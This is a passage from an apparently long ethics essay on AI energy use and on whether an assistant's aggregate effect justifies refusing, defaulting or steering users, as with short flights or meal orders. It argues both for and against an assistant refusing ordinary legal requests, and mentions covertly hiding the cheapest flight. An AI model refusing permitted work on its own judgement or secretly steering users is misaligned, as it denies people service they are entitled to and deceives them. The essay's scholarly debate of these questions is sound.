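Many people use AI's large total effect to argue against AI itself. Gulf News' *You made AI photos, from Ghibli to the 80s* calls one ChatGPT prompt "close to nothing" and blames the infrastructure that answers billions of them. According to Space Daily's *The energy debate around AI keeps anchoring on the watt-hours* (2026), the figure that matters is the 415 terawatt-hours of electricity that the world's data centres used in 2024. A terawatt-hour is a billion of the kilowatt-hours shown on a household electricity bill.

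A good recent estimate from the research institute Epoch AI is that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). A microwave uses more than that in ten seconds. An average American household would have to send over 400 such messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1 per cent.

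Figures that cover only answering prompts are lower. Google gives 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini app. TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* reports that no independent body has verified this figure, and that critics object to Google comparing its median with their averages. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large models. They work at Microsoft, so they have an interest in the result, but their figure is close to several others. They also found that some widely quoted estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they ignored how efficiently big data centres run.

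Using 0.6 watt-hours takes a tiny share of one person's daily energy, and the share stays just as tiny when many people do the same. The physicist David MacKay made this point in *Sustainable Energy* about the common advice to switch off phone chargers, writing that "if everyone does a little, we'll achieve only a little." A charger left on uses 0.01 kilowatt-hours a day, the same energy as driving an average car for one second. The average European uses about 125 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, so switching the charger off saves one part in 12,500. If 60 million people do it, they save 600,000 kilowatt-hours a day, but together they use 7.5 billion, so the saving is still one part in 12,500.

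Masley, in *For the climate, little things don't add up*, applies the same reasoning to AI. He imagines somebody who stops the microwave one second early and claims to have found a cheat code for climate change, because everyone could do it. Masley estimates that all AI, not just chatbots, emitted around 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, or 0.07 per cent of the world's emissions. He also worries that a campaign against prompts could crowd out advice that matters more, because people will make only a few changes for the climate.

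MacKay and Masley are right about priorities. Someone with an hour to spend on the climate shouldn't spend it on phone chargers. But a small share of a huge harm can still be a large harm. By Bressler's estimate, 30 million tonnes of CO2 cause about 6,800 deaths. MacKay himself tells people to switch the charger off, since doing so takes almost no effort. Masley goes too far when he says that one person's emissions will "literally never matter". If that were true of each person, then by Gibbard's sum it would also be true of everyone's emissions together.

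Whether a prompt is worth its emissions depends on what the user gets from it. At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, a prompt that uses 0.6 watt-hours emits about 0.2 grams of carbon dioxide. By Broome's tentative figures for life lost, also used for the airline seat, this shortens other people's lives by a total of 2 to 33 thousandths of a second. If each answer saves the user a minute of looking something up, a billion prompts save users about 1,900 years and shorten other people's lives by a total of between a month and a year. Losing a minute of life is worse than wasting one, but even if it is a hundred times worse, the benefit is at least 18 times the harm, for one prompt or for a billion.

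This calculation leaves out illness and other damage, and many prompts save less than a minute. Under the harshest of those assumptions, a prompt that saves less than about three seconds isn't worthwhile.

The 415 terawatt-hours also include video streaming, online banking and everything else that runs in a data centre. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* repeats a rough calculation by the International Energy Agency for AI alone. Ten billion text queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use 3.65 terawatt-hours a year. AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, so those queries would account for only about 2 per cent. Companies don't publish where the rest goes, but Ritchie thinks it most likely goes to AI inside search engines, social media, advertising and business software. A person who gives up chatbots because of the total is therefore giving up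 a very small part of it.

Coding agents differ because they work through a task in many steps and reread their notes at each one. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather calculates from his own records that the 1,138 prompts he typed over eight weeks used about 170 kilowatt-hours, or around 150 watt-hours each, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 290. newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg report, gives an estimate of about 76 watt-hours for one complex task on Anthropic's Claude Fable model.

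A prompt that uses 150 watt-hours shortens other people's lives by a total of between 0.6 and 8 seconds. If losing a minute of life is a hundred times worse than wasting one, the prompt has to save its user between 1 and 14 minutes to be worthwhile. An agent that does an afternoon's data analysis easily saves that much. Hausfather contrasts using five agents on a hard research problem with using them to settle a bar bet, which could well save too little time. He recommends avoiding frivolous use rather than abstaining. His own heavy use would emit about 370 kilograms in a year, roughly 2 per cent of an average American's footprint.

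The easiest way to reduce the total harm may not depend on users. Hausfather calculates that running the same work on mostly clean electricity would cut his footprint by about 90 per cent. That would lower h without changing b. Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025) reports Matthew Roling's similar view that responsibility lies with companies and regulators, who decide where data centres go and what powers them.

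Bowman reaches a similar conclusion with a weaker argument. He says one user's choice has no effect on whether companies build data centres. This is the inefficacy excuse again, and he gives no evidence that demand is far from a level that would trigger more building. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year, partly because more people are using the models. In a market growing that quickly, nobody can be confident that companies ignore demand.

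The economist Gernot Wagner gives another reply to MacKay, one that doesn't rely on quantities. He agrees that not every little bit helps, but in *The planet won't notice you recycle, and your vote doesn't count* he still tells people to recycle and cycle to work, because it is right and because it teaches them values they need for bigger changes. If he is right, a person has the same reason to do these things however many others do them, so the number of users an assistant has doesn't strengthen that reason.

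Local harms are the strongest reason to worry about AI's total electricity use. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods after the AI company xAI installed gas turbines for a data centre nearby. Dividing that pollution by the number of prompts obscures that a few people breathe it. Someone might reasonably think that a serious illness for one neighbour matters more than any number of saved minutes. On that view, the total matters because tiny amounts of pollution add up to an illness. But the complaint is about where the pollution goes, and the company could address it with pollution controls or a different site while handling just as many prompts.

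The harm a request does also depends on the local grid. Ritchie says data centres use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, but only about 1.5 per cent of the world's. An extra megawatt may do little harm on a grid with plenty of spare capacity and a lot on one near its limit. Comparing a million b's with a million h's gives the same result as comparing one b with one h only when h is constant. When h changes with the number of requests, acting on many users at once can weaken or strengthen the case for restraint.

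### Traffic, where acting on many users weakens the reason

Suppose a town's morning drive takes 20 + 0.02n minutes when n cars are on the road. With 1,000 cars, the drive takes 40 minutes. If one driver stays at home, everyone else arrives 1.2 seconds earlier, which nobody will notice. But 999 people save that time, so the driver saves the others about 20 minutes in total. A driver who says "one more car makes no difference" is ignoring those 20 minutes.

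Suppose an assistant plans the journeys of 200 of these drivers and persuades them all to stay off the road. The drive then takes 36 minutes. Each of the remaining 800 drivers saves 4 minutes, for a total of 3,200 minutes, or 16 minutes per car removed. In general, removing k of the 1,000 cars saves the other drivers a total of 0.02 × k × (1,000 − k) minutes.

| Cars removed | Drive time for the rest | Total saved by the rest | Saved per car removed |
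|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.98 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 200 | 36 minutes | 3,200 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 500 | 30 minutes | 5,000 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 800 | 24 minutes | 3,200 minutes | 4 minutes |

The saving per car removed shrinks because fewer people are left on the road to benefit. The assistant's total effect is far larger than any one driver's, but its reason to keep each driver off the road is weaker than the reason that driver had when deciding alone.

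Comparing total harm with total benefit can change the conclusion. Suppose each of the 200 drivers would lose 18 minutes' worth of benefit by staying at home. If one driver stays at home, the others gain 20 minutes in total and she loses 18, so she should stay at home. If all 200 stay at home, the others gain 3,200 minutes and the 200 lose 3,600. Persuading 50 of them would produce a small net gain, but persuading 100 would produce none. An assistant that reasoned correctly about each user separately, and so advised all 200 to stay at home, would do more harm than good.

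The assistant does much better if it can tell the drivers apart. Let 50 of the 200 have trips that are worth only 5 minutes to them, such as a drive to a shop that is open all day, while the other 150 still value theirs at 18. If only the 50 stay at home, the other drivers save 950 minutes and the 50 lose 250, which leaves a gain of 700. If all 200 stay at home, the gain is only 250. (All these figures assume that nobody else drives into the space that opens up.)

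### A buffer, where acting on many users supplies the reason

The chicken supplier from earlier cuts its orders only in lots of 10,000 meals. Suppose it makes 100,000 meals a week, sells a steady 94,000, and will cut one lot if sales fall to 90,000. Everybody involved knows this. If one customer stops buying, the supplier throws away one more meal and its orders stay the same. Even if 3,000 customers stopped, it would not cut its orders.

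Suppose an assistant handles enough orders to stop 5,000 purchases. Sales fall to 89,000, and the supplier makes 90,000 meals instead of 100,000, which is two fewer for each customer who stopped buying. Half of the reduction is meals those customers would have eaten, and the other half is meals the supplier had been throwing away.

| Purchases that stop | Meals no longer made | Meals per purchase stopped |
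|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,999 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 14,000 | 20,000 | 1.43 |

Suppose each meal gives the person who eats it 3 units of benefit, and making it does 2 units of harm whether or not anybody eats it. One customer who gives up a meal loses 3 units of benefit and prevents no harm, so she has no reason to stop. If 5,000 customers give up their meals, they lose 15,000 units of benefit and prevent 20,000 units of harm, so in this case the assistant has a reason that none of its users had.

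Stopping more purchases isn't always better, however. If the assistant stops 10,000, customers lose 30,000 and the harm prevented is still 20,000. If it stops only 3,000, they lose 9,000 and no harm is prevented. Stopping 4,000 would have been enough, so 1,000 of the 5,000 customers gave up their meals unnecessarily. The best policy would stop only the 4,000 customers who would miss the meal least.

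The assistant also needs to know where the trigger is. If it knows only that the supplier works in lots of 10,000, then 5,000 fewer purchases have a 50 per cent chance of removing a lot. The expected reduction is 5,000 meals, or one per purchase, the same as for one customer with the same information. Preventing 2 units of harm then means giving up 3 units of benefit, so the reason disappears. The assistant's scale gives it a new reason only if it also knows where the trigger is, and most assistants don't.

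Leakage makes the requirement harder to meet. If four in five customers order a similar meal from the same supplier by another route, the assistant has to turn away 20,000 people to stop 4,000 purchases. Those 4,000 people lose 12,000 units between them. If the other 16,000 each lose half a unit in hassle, the total loss is 20,000 units, equal to the harm the policy prevents.

This can also happen without a trigger. Say ten motorboats are enough to ruin a quiet lake completely, and 40 go out on it every Sunday. Removing one boat, or even 20, wouldn't help the swimmers, but an assistant that books all 40 could give them a silent Sunday. The last boats removed do the most good because the damage levels off, unlike in the traffic example, where each extra car does more harm than the one before, so the first car removed does the most good.

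### When the total matters

A model's total effect is a new reason for restraint when a single request has almost no effect but the requests the model could change do have an effect together. Even then, a policy of restraint must prevent more harm per request than the average user loses.

The total is also useful when people have wrongly rounded a small harm down to zero. Multiplying the harm can then reveal a reason they overlooked, though it doesn't create one. This matters most when the benefit is also small, because people then have little cause to check.

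Long chatbot answers are a possible example. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries a day would use about 0.7 gigawatt-hours (700,000 kilowatt-hours). If a tenth of them were long queries, of the kind that reasoning models and agents produce, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and that tenth would use more than 60 per cent of it. If a quarter of the long answers were no more useful to the people who asked than short ones would have been, replacing them with short ones would save 0.25 gigawatt-hours a day. Generating that much electricity at the average American emission rate releases about 31,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which would cause roughly seven deaths by Bressler's estimate.

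No single user would notice or care about that waste, and the developer could remove it without taking away anything users valued. Doing so would save about half as much as the assistant in the flight example saved by refusing 5 million bookings. But that total is no reason to shorten the other three-quarters of the long answers, because people wanted those.

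## Decide what can fairly be asked of one user

A policy of restraint can prevent more harm than it causes and still treat some users unfairly. A traveller whose assistant refuses to book her flight might accept every number in the developer's calculation and still ask why she should be the one to lose her holiday. Step 6 of the argument has to be justified to her, because it moves from the model's reason to reduce a total harm to restraining each person who adds to it.

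According to Le Pargneux's *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may reject a principle because it makes them worse off, treats them unfairly or takes away their freedom. On this view, a large total benefit isn't enough to justify a policy if one user has a stronger complaint against it than anybody would have without it. Refusal gives users the most to complain about, so it is the best test case.

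### What one user can be charged with

A user may object that they are being held responsible for what other people do. In the chicken example, the supplier cuts 10,000 meals once 4,000 customers stop buying, which prevents 20,000 units of harm. The assistant stops 5,000 customers from buying, and each loses 3 units of benefit. The developer could attribute three different amounts of harm to one of these customers.

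| Charge | Harm set against her loss of 3 units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her marginal effect | 0 | Restraining her is not justified |
| An equal share of the block effect | 4 | Restraining her is justified, but only just |
| The whole total | 20,000 | Almost any loss to her is justified |

Holding her responsible for the whole total is a mistake. The developer would be blaming each of 5,000 people for the same 10,000 meals, assigning 100 million units of blame for 20,000 units of harm. This reasoning could also justify taking far more from her than a meal. Campaigners make the same mistake if they tell a traveller how many people flying kills and expect her holiday to outweigh all those deaths.

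Her marginal effect is zero because the other 4,999 buyers are enough to trigger the cut. That correctly describes what her own meal changes, but it is an odd measure of what she owes. If the assistant had stopped exactly 4,000 buyers, including her, any one of them could have prevented the cut by buying again, so each buyer's marginal effect would be the full 20,000 units. By this measure, she would be responsible for all 20,000 units if the assistant had stopped 4,000 buyers, and for none if it had stopped 4,001.

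An equal share doesn't jump like this, and the shares add up to the harm prevented. But Parfit warned against using shares to decide what to do. In one version of his mine rescue, a woman can either join three others on a platform to save 100 miners, or go elsewhere and save ten people by herself while a spare rescuer takes her place. Her share of the mine rescue would be 25 lives, but she should go elsewhere, because then 110 people live instead of 100.

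A developer that reasons from shares can make the same mistake, by taking credit for results that would have happened without its policy. It should judge whether a policy is worth having by the block effect, after allowing for what other people would do anyway. The equal share then helps it judge whether the policy takes too much from one person. Here each buyer gives up 3 units and her share of the result is 4, so the complaint that she is paying for other people's meals fails.

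A developer might prefer a simpler reply, that the buyer belongs to a group that does harm and should leave it. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that belonging to a group isn't enough to give someone a reason to act. Some defenders of this idea count groups that are merely possible. She answers that a person would then have a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because if everyone in the city did so at once there would be a stampede. Even when the group is real, she thinks people find the reason convincing only because they assume the individual's act could help. The chicken buyer's act could help while nobody knows how many others will stop, but not if the assistant has already got 4,500 people to stop and everybody knows that this is enough.

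### Contributors who are not alike

Equal shares make sense for the chicken meals because the buyers are interchangeable. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn 2023) contains an example in which the contributors differ. Twenty people release chemical A into a lake, 30 release B and 40 release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together the three produce a gas that kills six people. Any amount of each is enough, so the gas would still form if any one person held back.

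The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a general way to divide a joint result in 1953. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and charge each with the change that occurs when they arrive. Then average that charge over every possible order of arrival:

Shapley value = (sum, over all orders, of the change when this person arrives) / (number of orders)

Suppose that only two chemicals are needed to form the gas, and that Ada releases A while Ben and Bea each release B. The three can act in six possible orders. In four of them, Ada's release forms the gas, because Ben or Bea has already released B. Ben's release forms it in one order, and Bea's in the other. Ada's charge is therefore two-thirds of the harm, and Ben's and Bea's are a sixth each.

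The same method gives these charges for Kahn's 90 people.

| Chemical | People | Marginal effect of each | Equal share of the deaths | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.147 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.061 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.031 |

Everyone bears some responsibility, but people who release A bear almost five times as much as people who release C, because fewer people supply A and each of them is more likely to be the one who completes the mixture. Parfit had suggested that only the smallest group that could have prevented the harm does wrong, which here means the 20 people who release A. Kahn objects that their group is the smallest mostly by luck, and that their relation to the deaths is much the same as everyone else's.

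For the 5,000 chicken buyers, the Shapley value is the same as the equal share. In each possible order of stopping, exactly one buyer is the 4,000th to stop, and each buyer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that one. Her Shapley value is therefore 20,000 / 5,000, or 4 units. The two rules give different results when buyers contribute different amounts, for example if one of them is a caterer who orders 3,000 meals.

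Courts have had to divide harm among contributors too. Judith Sindell had tumours that she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had sold the drug, and she couldn't show whose pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue a group of companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its share of sales unless it could prove it hadn't made the pills. A company with 20 per cent of the sales probably caused about 20 per cent of the injuries, so over many lawsuits it would pay for roughly the harm it had done.

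Market-share liability could be applied to an assistant's emissions because tonnes of carbon dioxide are as interchangeable as the pills. An assistant that books 50 million short flights would then have to answer for all 5 million tonnes they emit, although the refusals in the worked example would have prevented only 60,000. Market share may be a reasonable way to divide compensation for past harm among companies that sold a dangerous drug, but it measures the footprint, so a developer can't use it to show that restraining users would achieve anything. Sindell's damages would also go to the injured person, whereas a traveller who loses a flight compensates nobody.

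### The other 1,000 buyers

Restraining any 4,000 of the 5,000 buyers would have been enough, so no buyer can say that she is one of the 1,000 the assistant didn't need to restrain. But each can say that the developer had no reason to stop all 5,000.

A developer that didn't know the exact trigger has a defence. Kahn points out that a rule binding only the smallest sufficient group fails as soon as one member ignores it. Suppose one in ten restrained buyers gets the same meal from the same supplier some other way. If the assistant restrains 4,000 people, only about 3,600 stop buying and the supplier cuts nothing. Restraining 4,500 would almost certainly work, which justifies restraining 500 of the 1,000 extra buyers as a safety margin, but not the other 500.

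When the developer knows that it has restrained more buyers than necessary, it should let some of them order normally. It could let each of the 5,000 do so one week in five, so that about 4,000 hold back each week, or it could pick the 4,000 by lottery. If buyers take turns, each one's average loss falls from 3 units a week to 2.4, and the supplier still makes 10,000 fewer meals. A developer that learns only afterwards that 4,000 would have been enough hasn't wronged anybody by guessing too high, but it would wrong the buyers if it then kept restraining all 5,000.

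### A whole trip for a sliver of harm

A traveller could also complain that she loses a whole trip while the developer prevents very little harm. By Broome's estimate, her seat on a short flight shortens other people's lives by a total of between 20 minutes and four and a half hours. Spread over eight billion people, that is at most two millionths of a second each.

Scanlon's theory seems to support her, because he doesn't let many small complaints add up to outweigh one large one. In his example, a technician, Jones, is trapped under equipment at a television station, in agony from electric shocks, while a huge audience watches a World Cup match. Rescuers can free him only by stopping the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has nearly as much to lose as Jones. Likewise, nobody loses as much from the traveller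 taking one seat as she would lose by giving it up.

But the same theory can be used against her. The developer in the worked example refused 5 million bookings and so prevented about 14 deaths. If we compare people one at a time, each of those 14 loses their life, and no traveller loses more than a trip. The million lost trips can't be added together, just as the viewers' disappointments couldn't, so the developer ought to refuse the bookings. The model's scale would then matter a great deal, because tiny harms across millions of bookings amount to whole deaths.

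This argument is too strong, because it would also forbid newspaper deliveries, since delivery vans kill people every year. Some contractualists avoid this result by comparing people's prospects before anybody knows who will be harmed. With 14 deaths among eight billion people, the average person's risk from the bookings is about 1 in 570 million, and few people would give up a weekend away to avoid it. Even if somebody in a very hot country faced 100 times that risk, it would be only about 1 in 6 million. Other contractualists reply that 14 people will still die, and that a victim's complaint is no weaker just because nobody could name the victim in advance.

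Comparing prospects seems the better method when a harm is spread across the world, and the traveller's complaint then succeeds. The complaint is much weaker when the danger falls on a few identifiable people, such as the neighbours of a polluting power plant, because their prospects may be much worse than the average.

Travellers may also feel that they deserve their flights. Clancy (2024), in *Jet Travel and Desert*, goes further and argues that for many people it would be wrong to promise never to fly again except in an emergency, as groups such as We Stay on the Ground in Sweden encourage people to do. Clancy argues that people who make this promise out of concern for others show virtue and so deserve better lives, but that giving up travel makes their lives worse. If one person's flights make no difference to the climate, nothing outweighs this loss. He thinks the argument requires a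 large sacrifice, so it doesn't apply to a promise to avoid flying for a year.

This does little to help a traveller who has been refused. She hasn't volunteered to give up anything, so she hasn't earned the reward Clancy has in mind, and losing one weekend isn't like losing all future travel. Clancy also allows that an organisation that persuades thousands of people not to fly might prevent real harm, and might even be obliged to keep doing it. He accepts the strange result that promoting a promise could be right even though it is wrong for each person to make it.

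His claim that a lifetime of flying harms nobody is the weak point. He compares the flying to pouring 100 quarts of water into a flooding river, and relies on common sense to say that this is too little to matter. But if a keen traveller's flights emit 50 tonnes over a lifetime, Bressler's estimate implies that they cause about one 90th of a death, which is not obviously negligible.

### "What if everyone did that?"

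Many people would answer the complaint about slivers by asking what would happen if everyone flew. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether people judge individual acts this way.

In their main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so his using it would do no harm. In one version, the others aren't interested because they already have enough fish. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided not to, out of concern for the lake.

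Levine and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and excluded almost 400 who failed questions about the story. Of the rest, 76 per cent thought John could use the hook when nobody else wanted it, but only 44 per cent thought so when everyone did. In another experiment, the others all wanted to use the hook but were committed to traditional fishing. Among the 250 people who passed the checks, 93 per cent accepted John's using the hook when no number of hooks could hurt the fish, compared with 51 per cent when more than five would. So the participants were reacting to the danger of many people using the hook, not just to the others' restraint.

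Participants also cared about harm to people other than John. In a third experiment, John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new engine oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it. His own business would be fine either way. About 71 per cent accepted his use of the oil when nobody else wanted to use it, and 42 per cent accepted it when everyone did.

Not everyone reasons like this. When 350 people judged the fishing story with different numbers of interested fishermen, 55 per cent always said John could use the hook and 18 per cent always said he couldn't. The other 27 per cent changed their answer, mostly around the number at which the fish would start to suffer. In a simpler test with children aged 4 to 11, 143 of the 180 who heard both stories gave the same verdict on each. Of the rest, 26 were stricter when everyone wanted to do the same thing, and 11 were stricter when nobody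 else did.

The results give only limited support for restraining the traveller. The participants judged whether John may use the hook, not whether the shop should refuse to sell it to him. John may also have seemed to be taking advantage of the other fishermen in the main story, who had given up something they wanted. In a separate group, 56 per cent said that this unfairness was a convincing reason why his act was wrong. But most of the traveller's fellow passengers haven't given up anything. Levine and colleagues also studied only harms with a threshold, and left open whether people reason the same way about harms that grow with each act, as emissions do.

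Treating the question as a ban would also forbid too much. Kahn considers a rule against every kind of act that sometimes adds up to serious harm. It would stop any well-off person from buying a home in a working-class neighbourhood, because the area gentrifies if too many do. She rejects it because people could accept less restrictive rules that prevent the harm just as well. Her preferred rule uses Nefsky's conditions for helping, which short flights meet and most house purchases don't.

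### Users of other assistants go free

A traveller may accept that flights should be cut and still object that her assistant is the only one refusing to book them. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the legal philosopher Liam Murphy defends a principle that fits her objection. He argues that even when others do less than their share to help, nobody has to sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone did their part.

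Suppose the number of short flights has to fall by a tenth from a billion a year. If everyone did their part, the assistant's users would give up 5 million of their 50 million flights. If nobody else cuts back, the developer could try to make up the difference by refusing all 50 million, but that would achieve only half of the reduction. By Murphy's principle, it may ask users to give up only 5 million. So a user still owes her share when others don't do theirs, but she doesn't owe more.

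Critics of Murphy imagine two adults standing near two drowning children. If one adult walks away, Murphy's principle seems to let the other save one child and then go home, which is very hard to believe. The principle is also about helping people, not harming them. A factory can't justify poisoning a river by pointing out that the factory next door does the same. Likewise, if flying harms people, a traveller can't excuse her own part by pointing to passengers who booked elsewhere.

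She does have a fair complaint about how the developer chose her. Her seat does the same harm as one booked through a rival, so, like the people who happened to release chemical A, she bears an extra burden because of luck. The burden also falls unevenly among the assistant's own users. Those who know how to book elsewhere lose only a few minutes, and the people who lose their trips are those who find it hard to switch, perhaps because they are old, disabled or unsure of the local language. High leakage therefore makes a refusal less fair as well as less effective.

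Kahn thinks individuals have a duty to work with others to create or improve institutions that prevent the harm reliably and share the burden fairly. Until those exist, people should hold back when serious harm is close. A rule that applied to every booking service would properly remedy the traveller's complaint, because customers of rival services would not be exempt.

### An assistant that was meant to serve its user

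The traveller may also object that an assistant she uses to get things done should be loyal to her, and should not weigh her wishes against the interests of strangers. Developers encourage this expectation to some extent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for user freedom among the aims of its framework for how models should behave.

The best reply is that serving someone doesn't mean doing whatever they want. An accountant works for her client but won't help him hide income, and she doesn't betray him by telling him so. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful to the people it works with "as well as to society". But this reply may not cover a legal, ordinary flight, because the accountant can point to a law, while the assistant can point only to its developer's opinion of short flights.

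*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for people's well-being, criticises the idea that respecting a user means doing what they ask. It argues that current assistants mostly either comply or bluntly refuse, when they could challenge the user, ask for her reasons or point out a trade-off and still leave her in control. It also faults companies for tuning assistants to satisfy each user and checking the effects on society only afterwards.

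The complaint about loyalty therefore isn't justified when an assistant openly disagrees with its user, but it is when the assistant pretends to search for her while hiding the cheapest flight. She can't protect her interests if she doesn't know the assistant is working against them.

### Travellers who already pay for their carbon

A traveller whose ticket includes a carbon charge may say that she has already paid for the harm. The English economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic argument for such charges in 1920. If an act harms third parties, the government should tax it by the amount of harm that one more such act does. People will then do it only if it is worth more to them than the harm it does to others.

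In the morning drive example, when 950 cars are on the road, one more driver delays the others by 19 minutes in total. If the town charges her the equivalent of 19 minutes, she drives only if her trip is worth that much. Pigou's tax therefore puts a price on the marginal effect, whereas the Shapley value divides up a total.

When there is a trigger, the tax has to be based on a purchase's expected effect. A chicken buyer who doesn't know where the trigger is would pay a tax of 2 units and still order the meal, since it is worth 3 units to her.

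If the carbon price covered the full harm of a seat, the developer would have no reason to restrain a traveller willing to pay it. But real prices may be too low. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does €200 of harm and the price is €80, a seat that emits a tenth of a tonne does €20 of harm, and the traveller pays €8.

The unpaid €12 is a reason to discourage only trips worth between €8 and €20 more than the rest of the fare. If trip values are spread evenly between €0 and €100 above the rest of the fare, about 13 per cent of the people who still fly are in this range. A developer that refuses everyone would be wrong about the other 87 per cent, who would fly even at the full price. And if the price comes from a cap on total emissions, other firms may use the allowances that a refused traveller frees.

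So the higher the price she pays, the stronger the complaint is, and a low price is usually a reason to ask governments to raise it. But the payment doesn't fully answer the people who are harmed, because Pigou's tax goes to the government, and someone who loses a home in a flood has no better claim to the money than anybody else.

### Greater need

Two people may ask for the same flight, one for a fourth weekend away this year and the other to see a dying parent. Their seats do the same harm, but a rule that treats them alike takes far more from the person whose parent is dying.

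Kahn accepts exemptions for people with a strong reason, as long as the exemptions don't become common enough to bring the harm back. Her example is a city that bans petrol and diesel cars from its centre to protect people with asthma but exempts drivers with physical disabilities. Among the chicken buyers, the assistant could exempt up to 1,000 people, such as those who can't cook or can't afford anything else, without increasing production.

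A developer could reply that an assistant can't tell who needs a flight. If it asked, it would collect private details about illness and family trouble, and people would learn which story gets them a ticket. Someone with a good reason who doesn't like to talk about it would do worse than a fluent liar. Nefsky's imperfect obligation avoids this problem by leaving the decision to the traveller, who knows her own reasons and how often she has flown.

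The complaint about need is justified. A developer that can't recognise strong needs shouldn't enforce a rule that depends on recognising them.

### Who gave the company the authority?

Finally, a traveller may say that nobody elected the developer. If she thinks short flights are too harmful, she can vote for a party that will tax them, but she has no vote on how a company trains its model. Users can't amend Claude's constitution, and Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, notes that the constitution's values take priority over any instructions from a user.

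A company can answer that it doesn't need a vote to decide what it sells. A vegetarian restaurant doesn't wrong the customer who wants a steak, and a travel agent may specialise in rail holidays. The traveller is free to go elsewhere, and the developer isn't punishing her or taking anything that was hers.

Kahn prefers governments for reasons this answer leaves out. A government can give different people different tasks, spread the burden, and assure those who comply that others will too. Many people also accept that it has the right to make binding rules. A developer can't do most of this, even if its estimate of the harm is right. Walsh (2023) goes further in *Collective Impact*, arguing that individuals have no duty to change their behaviour in such cases because the duty falls on governments, regulators and those who profit from the harm.

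If Walsh is right about profit, a developer that takes a commission on flights should examine its own conduct before it restrains its customers. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) make a related complaint about AI in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*. They argue that carbon labels for AI products and advice to stop thanking chatbots encourage people to blame users for harms that companies and governments could prevent. They worry that talk about personal virtue pushes out talk about regulation, because public debate has limited room. Their argument doesn't excuse users who do real harm, but it counts against a developer that would rather turn away travellers than cut its own emissions or support a fuel tax.

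The harder it is for users to go elsewhere, the more authority a developer needs to refuse them. An assistant that books 5 per cent of flights needs little, like the vegetarian restaurant, but most of the people it refuses will fly anyway. An assistant that booked nearly all flights could stop people from flying. Its refusal would work much like a ban, except that nobody would have voted on it and no court would hear appeals. Its larger total effect would give a stronger reason to act, but would also strengthen the traveller's complaint about authority.

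## Choose between informing, defaults and refusal

Most of the traveller's complaints are about refusal, but a developer can respond to requests for short flights in other ways. Its assistant could mention the emissions, list the train first, plan a train journey unless she objects, or ask whether she is sure. It could also book the flight without comment. Or the developer could leave users alone and give its figures to a government that can tax fuel.

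### Seven ways to respond

| Response | Cost to the user | Likely leakage | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | None | None, since it restrains nobody | The total grows unnoticed |
| State the effect once | A few seconds of reading | Low | Lectures |
| List the lower-harm option first | Almost none | Low | Users take the order for a ranking by price or quality |
| Make it the default, with an open opt-out | One more message, or a worse trip if she doesn't notice | Low, rising as users learn to avoid it | Hidden steering |
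| Ask for confirmation | A delay | Low to moderate | People agree without reading |
| Refuse | The trip, or the trouble of booking elsewhere | High wherever rivals exist | Users leave |
| Leave the user alone and give the total to regulators | None now, perhaps a tax later | Depends on what the rule covers | Nobody acts on the figures |

The leakage entries are judgements, not measurements, based on the assumption that people who have changed their minds rarely buy the thing elsewhere, while people who still want it usually do.

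Complying without comment is right for the great majority of requests, because they do little harm or more good than harm. It can fail without anyone complaining, as with needlessly long answers, so the developer still has to check its total effect across users.

A single sentence about emissions lets the traveller decide, which fits Nefsky's idea of an imperfect obligation. If 5 million travellers each spend three seconds reading it, they spend about 4,200 hours in total. Suppose it persuades one in 100 to take the train, and one in ten of those later buys a plane ticket anyway. With the pass-through of 0.6 from the earlier example, and after subtracting the train's own emissions, the sentence saves about 1,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. By Broome's estimate, those emissions would shorten other people's lives by between 6,000 and 81,000 hours, so the sentence is worth the reading time.

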